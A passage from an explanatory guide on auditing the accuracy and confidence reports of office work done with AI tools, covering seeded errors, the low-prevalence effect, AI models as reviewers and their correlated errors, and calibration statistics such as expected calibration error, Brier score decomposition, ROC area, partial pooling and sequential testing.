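The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, though in firearms cases a satisfactory result could be an inconclusive answer. Unexpected results were caused by mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a cocaine sample that the quality team had contaminated. A firm should therefore have someone check each seeded error before using it.

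Airports seed on a much larger scale. Their scanners project images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, notify the screener afterwards, and record the share detected. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who score too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a detection rate of 88% at one European airport. But when 51 screeners there rated 600 of the images, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some of the 88% may reflect skill at spotting fakes. A figure planted in office work has the same problem if it is in a different font or is absurdly large.

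### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People can become much more likely to miss things when those things are rare. In a well-known experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, making targets appear in 1% of images instead of 50% raised the share of missed targets from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Office reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Smaller studies may also have exaggerated the effect.

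An audit's false-pass rate can therefore go out of date. If better AI tools cut the share of faulty outputs from 15% to 1%, reviewers who used to miss 30% of errors may start to miss more. The firm would need to measure the rate again with new seeds.

Seeds may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Mixing in 50 extra displays that did contain a T, and giving feedback only on those, helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays without increasing false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. A firm that plants only wrong figures may therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong figures but not at noticing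 a missing risk. Seeds also aren't a substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

### Using an AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could check all 10,000 of the invented firm's outputs. Its verdicts need the same correction as a person's (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025), so people still have to check enough outputs to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues asked whether this approach takes less human work than having people check a random sample without the AI.

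Eight AI models each judged the other seven models' answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, using the AI judge required fewer human checks than direct checking in only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, it did so in none.

Many of the judges were accurate, but this can mislead. If 85% of answers are right, a judge that passes everything is 85% accurate and useless. What matters is the difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates. When GPT-5.5 judged answers on MMMU-Pro, it passed 84% of right ones but also 40% of wrong ones. Choi and colleagues express the saving as a ratio. With accuracy *a*, true-pass rate *t* and false-pass rate *f*,

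direct checks / checks needed with a judge = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*)² / [*a*√(*t*(1 − *t*)) + (1 − *a*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge reduces the number of human checks needed. At the invented firm's accuracy of 80%, a judge that passes 98% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of about 1.8, so it would cut human checks nearly in half. If it passes only 90% of right outputs, the ratio drops to about 0.5 and the firm would need almost twice as many human checks as without the judge, even though 86% of the judge's verdicts would be correct. The best pair in the experiment had a ratio of 1.45.

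These ratios make the judge look better than it would in practice, because they assume unlimited AI verdicts and an ideal mix of right and wrong outputs for measuring its errors. But a firm could measure those errors once and use the results for several months, as long as the work, the workers' AI tool and the judge stayed the same. Office work also isn't multiple choice, so the 6 out of 56 is a reason for caution but doesn't predict results there. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises reporting a judge's error rates with any result, since corrected figures become unstable when the judge is poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

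### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI judge is especially likely to miss errors it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. A judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as right, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

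Confident mistakes may be the hardest for AI judges to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of one scoring model's most confident errors. AI judges repeated the model's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on those items, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items on which all nine members of an AI panel were wrong. If their errors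 had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Testing a judge on seeded errors can hide this problem. Suppose a judge passes 30% of the errors that people plant but 60% of the errors that the workers' AI tool makes, because the judge is prone to the same mistakes. When workers at the invented firm state 95% confidence, their true accuracy is 85%, but the judge would pass 92.3% of those outputs. Correcting that figure with the 30% rate gives an estimated accuracy of 92%, so a 10-point confidence gap would look like 3 points. The firm should therefore test an AI judge on errors that people have found in real outputs, and test it again whenever the judge or the workers' tool changes. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers.

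## How to measure calibration and discrimination

Suppose the reviewers have finished checking the invented firm's 200 sampled outputs, and that all their verdicts are correct. The results are these:

| Reported confidence | Checked | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 102 | 18 | 85% | +10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
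| All (mean 86%) | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | +6 points |

This table is the audit's most useful result. It shows that the firm can rely on confidence reports of 60% and 80% as stated, and that reports of 95% are 10 points too high.

A firm can also plot stated confidence on the horizontal axis against accuracy on the vertical axis. Statisticians call this plot a reliability diagram, and the line through its points is the calibration curve. Perfectly calibrated reports lie on the diagonal. Here two points are on the diagonal and the third is 10 percentage points below it.

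In the formulas, *c*ⱼ is the stated confidence at level *j*, *a*ⱼ is the accuracy at that level, and *w*ⱼ is the level's share of the firm's outputs. The shares here are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. As with the accuracy estimate, they come from the full list of outputs rather than the sample.

### The confidence gap and expected calibration error

In these symbols, the confidence gap is

gap = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ − Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

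Mean confidence is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.86. Accuracy is 160/200 = 0.80. The gap is 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Net confidence, as Caplin and colleagues call it, is the easiest measure to explain to a manager, and its sign shows whether people are too sure or not sure enough. Their results about who benefits from AI still held when they measured calibration separately at different confidence levels.

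The gap can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. If all 30 outputs at the 60% level had been right, instead of 18, accuracy would have been 172/200, or 86%, and the gap would have been zero, even though reported confidence was 10 points too high at one level and 40 points too low at another.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the direction of each difference:

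ECE = Σ *w*ⱼ |*c*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ|

For the 200 outputs, the expected calibration error is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.06. This equals the overall gap between confidence and accuracy because all the miscalibration is in one direction. In the altered example, the error would be 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the firm would know something was wrong.

Differences between confidence and accuracy can still cancel out within a confidence level. For example, the legal and marketing departments might each have produced 25 of the 50 outputs at the 80% level. If legal got 24 right and marketing got 16 right, the level looks perfectly calibrated, with 40 of 50 correct, even though legal was underconfident and marketing was overconfident.

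The same thing happens when workers use a slider and the firm has to group nearby reports. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) measured the calibration of an image-recognition model. With 15 groups, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice that. The firm also has to decide where a report of exactly 80% goes if one group ends at 80% and the next begins there. This can matter because people like round numbers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* calculated everything both ways and averaged the results. A form with fixed levels avoids both problems because the firm doesn't have to group reports.

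### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of the quadratic penalty (report − outcome)² across outputs. A right output (outcome 1) reported at 95% confidence has a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, while a wrong one (outcome 0) has a penalty of 0.95² = 0.9025.

| Reported confidence | Penalties for right outputs | Penalties for wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 102 × 0.0025 | 18 × 0.9025 | 16.5 |
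| 80% | 40 × 0.04 | 10 × 0.64 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 18 × 0.16 | 12 × 0.36 | 7.2 |

The penalties add up to 31.7, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.1585. Lower is better.

It's hard to know what to make of 0.1585 on its own. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts that are easier to interpret:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

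With *a* for overall accuracy, the parts are:

- reliability = Σ *w*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)² = 0.60 × 0.10² = 0.006
- resolution = Σ *w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *a*)² = 0.60 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0² + 0.15 × 0.20² = 0.0075
- uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*) = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

So 0.006 − 0.0075 + 0.16 = 0.1585, as before.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so, confusingly, a low figure is good. Resolution measures discrimination and is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Most of the resolution here comes from the 60% level, where work was much less accurate than average. Uncertainty depends only on how often the work is right.

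A firm shouldn't use Brier scores to compare teams that do different work, because uncertainty makes up nearly all of the score. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives figures for medical predictions that apply directly to workers' confidence reports. If somebody's reports are all 10 points off, their expected score rises by 0.01. If they report perfectly but move from work that is right 90% of the time to work that is right 80% of the time, it can rise by 0.07. The person who takes on harder work therefore looks far worse than the one who misjudges easy work. A low Brier score doesn't establish good calibration, and even somebody who knew the exact probability every time wouldn't score zero.

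The Brier skill score is a partial remedy. As *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation (2023)* explains, it compares a score with that of a naive system. The obvious naive system here reports 80% confidence for everything and scores 0.16. The firm's skill score is 1 − 0.1585/0.16, or about 1%, so by this measure its workers' confidence reports are barely more informative than no reports.

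That seems harsh, and miscalibration is part of the reason. If the firm read every "95%" as 85%, the reliability term would fall to zero, the Brier score would fall to 0.1525, and the skill score would rise to about 5%.

### The area under the ROC curve

A more direct measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right output has higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

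There are 160 × 40 = 6,400 possible pairs. A right output at 95% beats the 22 wrong outputs at lower levels, which gives 102 × 22 = 2,244 wins. A right output at 80% beats the 12 wrong ones at 60%, for another 40 × 12 = 480. Ties number 102 × 18 + 40 × 10 + 18 × 12 = 2,452. So the answer is

(2,724 + ½ × 2,452) / 6,400 = 0.617

This is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which gives the measure its name. *Knowing that you know that you know* describes how to draw this curve for confidence. Each possible cutoff gives one point, with the share of wrong outputs that reach the cutoff on the horizontal axis and the share of right outputs that reach it on the vertical axis. At a cutoff of 95%, those shares are 45% and 64%. At 80%, they are 70% and 89%. Joining these points to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot gives a curve with 0.617 of the square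 beneath it.

Fernandes and colleagues used the same scale, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reported 0.62 for logic problems, close to the invented firm's 0.617. The firm's figure has a standard error of about 0.05 because the sample contains only 40 wrong outputs.

The area depends only on the order of the reports, not their level. If everyone at the firm subtracted 30 points from every report, the area would still be 0.617, but the gap would change from +6 points to −24. Discrimination can also fade while the gap stays small, as it seemed to among the medical students studied by Roemer and colleagues. Before they used ChatGPT, each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.6. Afterwards it multiplied them by about 1.03, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 2.01.

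The choice of confidence levels on the form can also change the area, even when workers know their own work equally well. Suppose the form offered only 95% and 60%, and workers chose 95% for all the work they would have rated 80%. The area would drop to 0.594 because workers could no longer record a distinction they can still make. A firm should compare areas only between groups that used the same confidence levels.

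Task difficulty also affects the area under the ROC curve. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of discrimination on large datasets from psychology experiments. The area rose sharply when the same kind of task became easier. It also tended to rise when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to be higher on average, although *The future of metacognition research* describes the area as free of such bias. Both can be right, because adding the same amount to every report preserves their order, while recoding onto a limited scale changes which reports are tied.

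Rahnev's paper includes measures that correct for task difficulty. These corrections rely on a model of two-choice decisions, such as whether a picture contains a target, so it isn't clear what they would mean for a supplier brief. A simpler approach is to calculate the area separately for each type of work.

None of these measures is very reliable for one person without a lot of data. Rahnev calculated each measure from people's odd-numbered answers and again from their even-numbered ones. The average correlation between the two was 0.86 with 100 answers at a time, but only 0.42 with 50. If 100 people shared 200 checks, each would have only two.

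### The share of errors that are confident

Of the 40 errors in the sample, 18 were in outputs reported at 95% confidence, so confident errors make up 45% of all errors. If the firm rechecked every output below the top level, it would still miss nearly half of its errors.

The share of errors that workers rated at the top confidence level is the least technical measure and perhaps the one that managers will remember. But it depends on how much of all work gets that rating. Workers gave it to 60% of the firm's outputs, so if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, about 60% of errors would have it too. The actual 45% is alarming, but it also means that workers have some idea of where their errors are.

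A firm should also report the error rate at the highest confidence level. The 18 errors came from 120 outputs, a rate of 15%. If workers' stated confidence of 95% were accurate, the expected rate would be 5%, or 6 errors.

### A team that reports 80% on everything

Another team might have 200 checked outputs, 160 of them right, with every member reporting 80% every time, as Ines does.

| Measure | Invented firm | Team that always reports 80% |
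|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 0.06 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.06 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1585 | 0.1600 |
| Reliability | 0.006 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.617 | 0.5 |
| Errors found by rechecking the 30 least confident outputs | 12 | about 6 |

This team's reports are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to decide which outputs to review, so a reviewer would have to choose the 30 at random. *BRcal (2024)*, which describes software for adjusting probabilities, notes that someone who predicts the average rate for every event is calibrated but lacks "boldness", or spread in their predictions.

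The Brier scores are almost equal, which is a good reason to examine their components. The invented firm loses 0.006 through miscalibration and gains 0.0075 through discrimination, for a net gain of 0.0015.

The invented firm's problem, like Karl's, is the easier one to fix. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers similarly write that engineers can often fix an AI model's calibration afterwards with a formula, but that better discrimination usually requires changing the model. In an experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common, and they made better decisions with an AI whose confidence discriminated better.

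### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Expected calibration error has a serious flaw in small samples. It can't be negative, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add up instead of cancelling out.

Take a worker who is perfectly calibrated at 95%, and suppose the firm checks 20 of her outputs. She should have one error on average, but she may easily have none or two:

| Errors in 20 outputs | Probability | Measured accuracy | Apparent calibration error |
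|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 100% | 5 points |
| 1 | 37.7% | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 90% | 5 points |
| 3 | 6.0% | 85% | 10 points |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 80% or less | 15 points or more |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is about 3.6 points, even though her true calibration error is zero. With 80 outputs, the average would still be about 1.9 points, and with 200 about 1.2. If a firm ranked its workers by this measure, those with the fewest checks would tend to look worst, whatever their real calibration. Her confidence gap doesn't have this bias, because an apparent gap of +5 points in one sample offsets −5 in another.

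The problem grows with the number of levels, because each adds its own noise. Even if the invented firm's workers were perfectly calibrated at all three levels, a sample of 200 would show an expected calibration error of about 3.1 points on average.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same thing in simulations based on image-recognition models. They created a perfectly calibrated model, drew samples of 200 predictions, and sorted the predictions into 15 groups of equal width. The measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Groups with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than groups of equal width.

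Meteorologists worked out a correction that subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues give it for the squared error, which is Murphy's reliability:

debiased reliability = Σ *w*ⱼ[(*c*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)² − *a*ⱼ(1 − *a*ⱼ)/(*n*ⱼ − 1)]

where *n*ⱼ is the number of outputs checked at level *j*. For the 200 outputs:

| Reported confidence | Squared difference | Expected from chance | Difference × share |
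|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0100 | 0.1275/119 = 0.0011 | +0.0054 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.16/49 = 0.0033 | −0.0008 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.24/29 = 0.0083 | −0.0012 |

The correction lowers the total from 0.006 to 0.0033, although the true figure in the invented firm is 0.006. The corrected total is too low here because the sample happens to match the true accuracies exactly, which real samples almost never do. Over many samples of 200 from this firm, the uncorrected figure would average about 0.0086 and the corrected one 0.006, so the correction is right on average but can be wrong for any one sample.

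It can also produce a negative number. The worker with 20 outputs and one error would get −0.0025, which a firm should read as no sign of miscalibration.

Expected calibration error itself is harder to correct because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating many samples in which accuracy at each confidence level varies around the observed figure, then subtracting the average increase in the error. For the 200 outputs, the simulated average would be about 8.2 points instead of 6, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 points. (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers (2022)* replaces the simulation with an integral, which is faster.) Kumar and colleagues present their correction as a rule of thumb without a proof, and it removes only part of the bias when a level is truly calibrated, so the squared version is the safer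 choice.

### Intervals around the calibration curve

A corrected estimate is still a single number. An interval around the accuracy at each level is more informative. The example reliability diagram in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics (2025)* shows these intervals as error bars on every point.

The usual exact method, called Clopper–Pearson after the statisticians who published it in 1934, finds the range of true accuracies that could reasonably have produced the observed count. Most statistical software includes it. For the 200 outputs, it gives:

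| Reported confidence | Right / checked | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 102 / 120 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 80% | 40 / 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 60% | 18 / 30 | 60% | 41% to 77% |

The interval for the top level lies entirely below 95%. The other two intervals include the stated confidence, but they are wide enough to be consistent with a good deal of miscalibration too. The last row therefore shows only that we found no gap at 60%, which isn't enough to conclude that our workers are calibrated at that level.

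Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true accuracy, so the chance that at least one of the three will miss is higher than 5%. A firm that wants 95% confidence in all three at once can use a 98.3% interval for each. This raises the upper limit at the top level from 91% to only about 92%.

When workers state their confidence on a slider, there may be only a few outputs at each value. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) combines Clopper–Pearson limits into a continuous band around the calibration curve. The method's only assumption is that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, which lets results at one value help narrow the range at others. But the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow, so few firms could use it. This is another reason to prefer a form with fixed levels.

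Their example also shows why intervals are better than a yes-or-no test of calibration, which, with enough data, will detect differences too small to matter. They examined predictions of low birth weight in a large dataset. A standard test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the predictions were calibrated, yet the band showed that they were remarkably accurate at predicted risks below 10%, where accuracy mattered most.

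Some software calculates a confidence interval for the calibration error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the existing one and recalculating the error. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that these intervals miss the true error too often, especially when it is small. The paper provides an alternative interval that can include zero when the data are consistent with perfect calibration.

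### Reports that are too extreme and reports that lean one way

Suppose a worker reports 80% confidence in a set of outputs, but only two-thirds of them are right. Her high reports may be too high and her low ones too low, or she may be too optimistic at every level. A linear in log-odds model distinguishes these two patterns.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The model says that

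logit(accuracy) = α × logit(report) + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, reports are too close to 0% or 100%. Reports lean too high if β is negative and too low if it is positive.

One made-up worker has α = 0.5, which replaces the odds with their square root. Another has β = −0.69, which halves the odds.

| Report | Accuracy of the worker who is too extreme | Accuracy of the worker who leans high |
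|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 90% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

At 80% they are indistinguishable. At 20%, the worker who is too extreme is underconfident and the one who leans high is still overconfident.

In the white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, calibration error (Murphy's reliability) fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, among the novices who practised with the cautious AI. The log-odds model adds detail about what changed. Its α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while β started small and ended near zero, so the novices mostly became less extreme. On those averages, cells they rated 95% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 73% of the time before they saw the AI and 83% afterwards.

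The firm can fit the model with an ordinary logistic regression, using the verdict as the outcome and the logit of the report as the predictor. Reports of 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so the firm has to either not offer them on the form or replace them with values such as 1% and 99%. For the 200 outputs, α is 0.46, with a standard error of 0.17, and β is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.37. The reports are clearly too extreme, but it is hard to say whether they also lean in one direction.

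α and β need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, β describes reports of 50%, but nobody in the sample reported less than 60%, so its value is an extrapolation. Second, the model forces the calibration curve into a smooth shape. It estimates accuracy at the three confidence levels as 86%, 75% and 65%, but accuracy in the sample was 85%, 80% and 60%. Someone who saw only α and β would conclude that workers are overconfident at 80% and underconfident at 60%, but the counts show no sign of either.

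In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. They note that methods that assume no particular shape can detect miscalibration that a fitted line misses. The table is better than the model when there are three levels, but the model becomes more attractive with seven levels and a dozen checks at some of them, because it describes the whole pattern with two numbers.

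A firm can also use the fitted line to adjust workers' reported confidence, for instance by treating a reported 95% as 86%. Such adjustments can leave predictions too close together. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions (2023)* describes a variant that spreads the adjusted predictions as far apart as possible while maintaining at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, that they are calibrated.

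### Which measures to report

Most firms need only four measures:

| Measure | Result for the 200 outputs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each confidence level, with counts and intervals | 85%, 80% and 60% | Which reports can we take at face value? |
| Confidence gap | +6 points | Are people too sure or not sure enough overall? |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.617 | Do lower reports point to the errors? |
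| Confident errors, as a share of all errors and as a rate at the top level | 18 of 40, and 18 of 120 | How many errors would we miss if we rechecked only doubtful work? |

Expected calibration error adds little when there are only a few confidence levels, because anyone can see in the table whether differences cancel. It becomes useful when there are too many levels to read at a glance, and the firm should then report the debiased squared version. The Brier score is worth tracking if the firm bases a bonus on it, or if one team does the same kind of work every month. In both cases the firm should publish the score's three parts next to the total, because the total alone can improve when a team is given easier work.

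## How to tell a real gap from chance and find its cause

In the invented firm's sample, 18 of the 120 outputs reported at 95% confidence contained a material error, three times the 6 expected at that confidence.

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The interval for accuracy, 77% to 91%, excludes the stated 95%, and a perfectly calibrated team would make 18 or more errors in 120 only about 3 times in 100,000. *T-Cal*, by Lee and colleagues, describes this kind of exact test for predictions that take only a few values. The result would remain significant even if the firm divided the usual 5% threshold among its three confidence levels.

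The calculation treats the 120 outputs as independent. If 20 workers produced six each, and each worker's outputs were very alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.3), the interval would widen to roughly 75% to 95%, and the evidence against the team would be borderline. If the correlation were 0.02, the interval would hardly change.

### One worker with three errors

Tomas works at the same firm. Reviewers checked 20 outputs that he had marked 95%, and 17 were right. That is 85%, the same as the team's figure, but the confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. By chance alone, about 7.5% of perfectly calibrated workers would have three or more errors in 20, so a firm that flagged everyone with that many errors would wrongly flag those workers.

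The rule would also miss many overconfident workers. A worker whose "95%" outputs are right only 85% of the time has about a 60% chance of making three or more errors in 20. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, 80 calibrated and 20 overconfident by that much. The rule would flag about 18 people, 6 of them calibrated.

*Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) followed four doctors for three years as they read mammograms. In a single year, two fell below the benchmark for the share of screened women in whom they detected cancer. When all three years were combined, all four doctors performed adequately.

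Burnside and colleagues sort doctors into three groups instead of two. Performance is adequate if the whole interval meets the benchmark, inadequate if the whole interval misses it, and uncertain if the interval includes it. A firm can do the same, for example by setting a benchmark of 90% correct for work reported at 95% confidence. Tomas would then fall in the uncertain group. A worker whose outputs really were 95% right would need about 140 checks to count as adequate.

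### Looking at many workers at once

The more workers a firm tests, the more false alarms it gets. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the standard calculation, in which 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 100 workers, the threshold becomes 0.05%, and a worker with 20 checks would need at least six errors to be flagged. This nearly eliminates false flags, but a worker who is right 85% of the time has only a 7% chance of being flagged.

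A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Gelman and colleagues compare the methods on a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. The programme's effect was statistically significant at seven sites without a correction, six when controlling the false discovery rate, and five with Bonferroni. The less strict approach wouldn't help much with Tomas and his colleagues, though, because 20 checks contain too little information for any threshold to work well.

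Gelman and colleagues prefer partial pooling, which changes the estimates instead of the threshold. It treats each worker's result as evidence about that worker and the team's result as evidence about everyone in it, then combines the two:

pooled estimate = *w* × worker's accuracy + (1 − *w*) × team's accuracy

The weight *w* grows with the number of checks. Suppose the team's accuracy at the 95% level is 85% and the workers' true accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then *w* is *n*/(*n* + 51) for a worker with *n* checks, where 51 is 0.85 × 0.15 divided by 0.05². The firm can estimate the standard deviation from how much more the workers' results vary than chance alone would produce.

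| Right / checked | Worker's own accuracy | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 / 20 | 70% | 81% |
| 17 / 20 (Tomas) | 85% | 85% |
| 20 / 20 | 100% | 89% |
| 70 / 100 | 70% | 75% |

With 20 checks, most of the difference between the best and worst records disappears. With 100, a bad record counts for much more.

Tomas's estimate stays the same, but the range around it narrows to roughly 77% to 93%. He might have been calibrated, judging by his own record alone. But his colleagues are right only 85% of the time when they say "95%", so the same is probably true of him. Nothing suggests that he is worse than they are, so there is no reason to single him out.

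Pooled estimates also predict future performance better. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites earlier work in which estimates pulled towards the average predicted hospitals' future performance better than conventional ones did. But a very careless worker whose work has been checked only a few times will look closer to average than they are. Lawyers and marketers do different work, so the firm should pull each worker's estimate towards the average for their own group.

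### Why individuals need 100 judgments or more

The weight *w* also measures reliability, meaning the share of the variation in workers' results that reflects real differences between them. Authorities on postgraduate assessment treat 0.7 as a minimum, according to *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*. In that study of 105 general practitioners, about 27 patient ratings per doctor were enough to reach 0.7 for communication. The invented firm would need 119 checks per worker, because each right-or-wrong verdict gives little information about the worker.

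Psychologists arrive at similar numbers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. With 100 workers, the invented firm would check about 1.2 outputs per worker each month at the 95% level and need more than eight years to reach 119 per worker.

Rahnev found that people's discrimination scores changed a good deal from one day to another. Even with 400 judgments a day, most of the 17 measures had a test–retest reliability below 0.5. Average confidence was much steadier, with a reliability above 0.86 whatever the number of judgments. A firm can therefore learn fairly quickly that somebody tends to report high confidence, but it will struggle to rank people by how well their confidence picks out their own errors.

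### Checking one output at a time

When a firm has good reason to look at one person, such as a client complaint, it can check that person's outputs one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The firm first chooses two error rates to compare. For outputs reported at 95%, these could be 5%, which is what a calibrated worker would have, and 15%. After each check it updates a running score:

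- an error adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10
- a right output adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11, so it lowers the score slightly

An error raises the score because errors are three times as likely at the higher rate. About ten correct outputs cancel one error.

The firm also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a worker whose error rate is 15%, the limits are

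- act at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89
- clear the worker at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

Maghsoodloo works through the same limits for testing products in *Binomial and Sequential Testing*, course notes on reliability engineering, and calls 5% and 10% the most common choices.

A worker with no errors is cleared after 21 outputs, since 20 bring the score only to −2.22. A worker with one error needs 31 right outputs. The firm acts after three errors if they come within the first six outputs, or after four within the first 17. Tomas's 17 right outputs and three errors give a score of 1.40, so the firm should keep checking unless all three errors came within the first six outputs. Another 33 right outputs in a row would clear him, while two more errors in his next few outputs would take him over the upper limit.

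On average, the test takes about 40 checks for a calibrated worker and 34 for one with a 15% error rate. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 70. According to *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a report from the US Census Bureau, Wald's test comes close to the smallest possible average number of checks when the true rate is one of the two being compared. The test is less helpful when the true rate falls between them. For workers with a 10% error rate, it would take about 50 checks on average, and the firm would act against roughly half of them.

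The test can also use outputs from every confidence level. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a version for hospitals that adjusts each case for the patient's predicted risk. In an audit, the worker's own report supplies the prediction. If the firm tests whether the odds of an error are three times what the worker claimed, the steps are:

| Reported confidence | An error adds | A right output subtracts |
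|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.59 |

An error in work marked 60% confident counts half as much as one in work marked 95%, because the worker gave some warning.

### Why the firm can't just keep testing

Running an ordinary significance test every month until the result is clear raises the risk of a false alarm, because each extra test is another chance for one.

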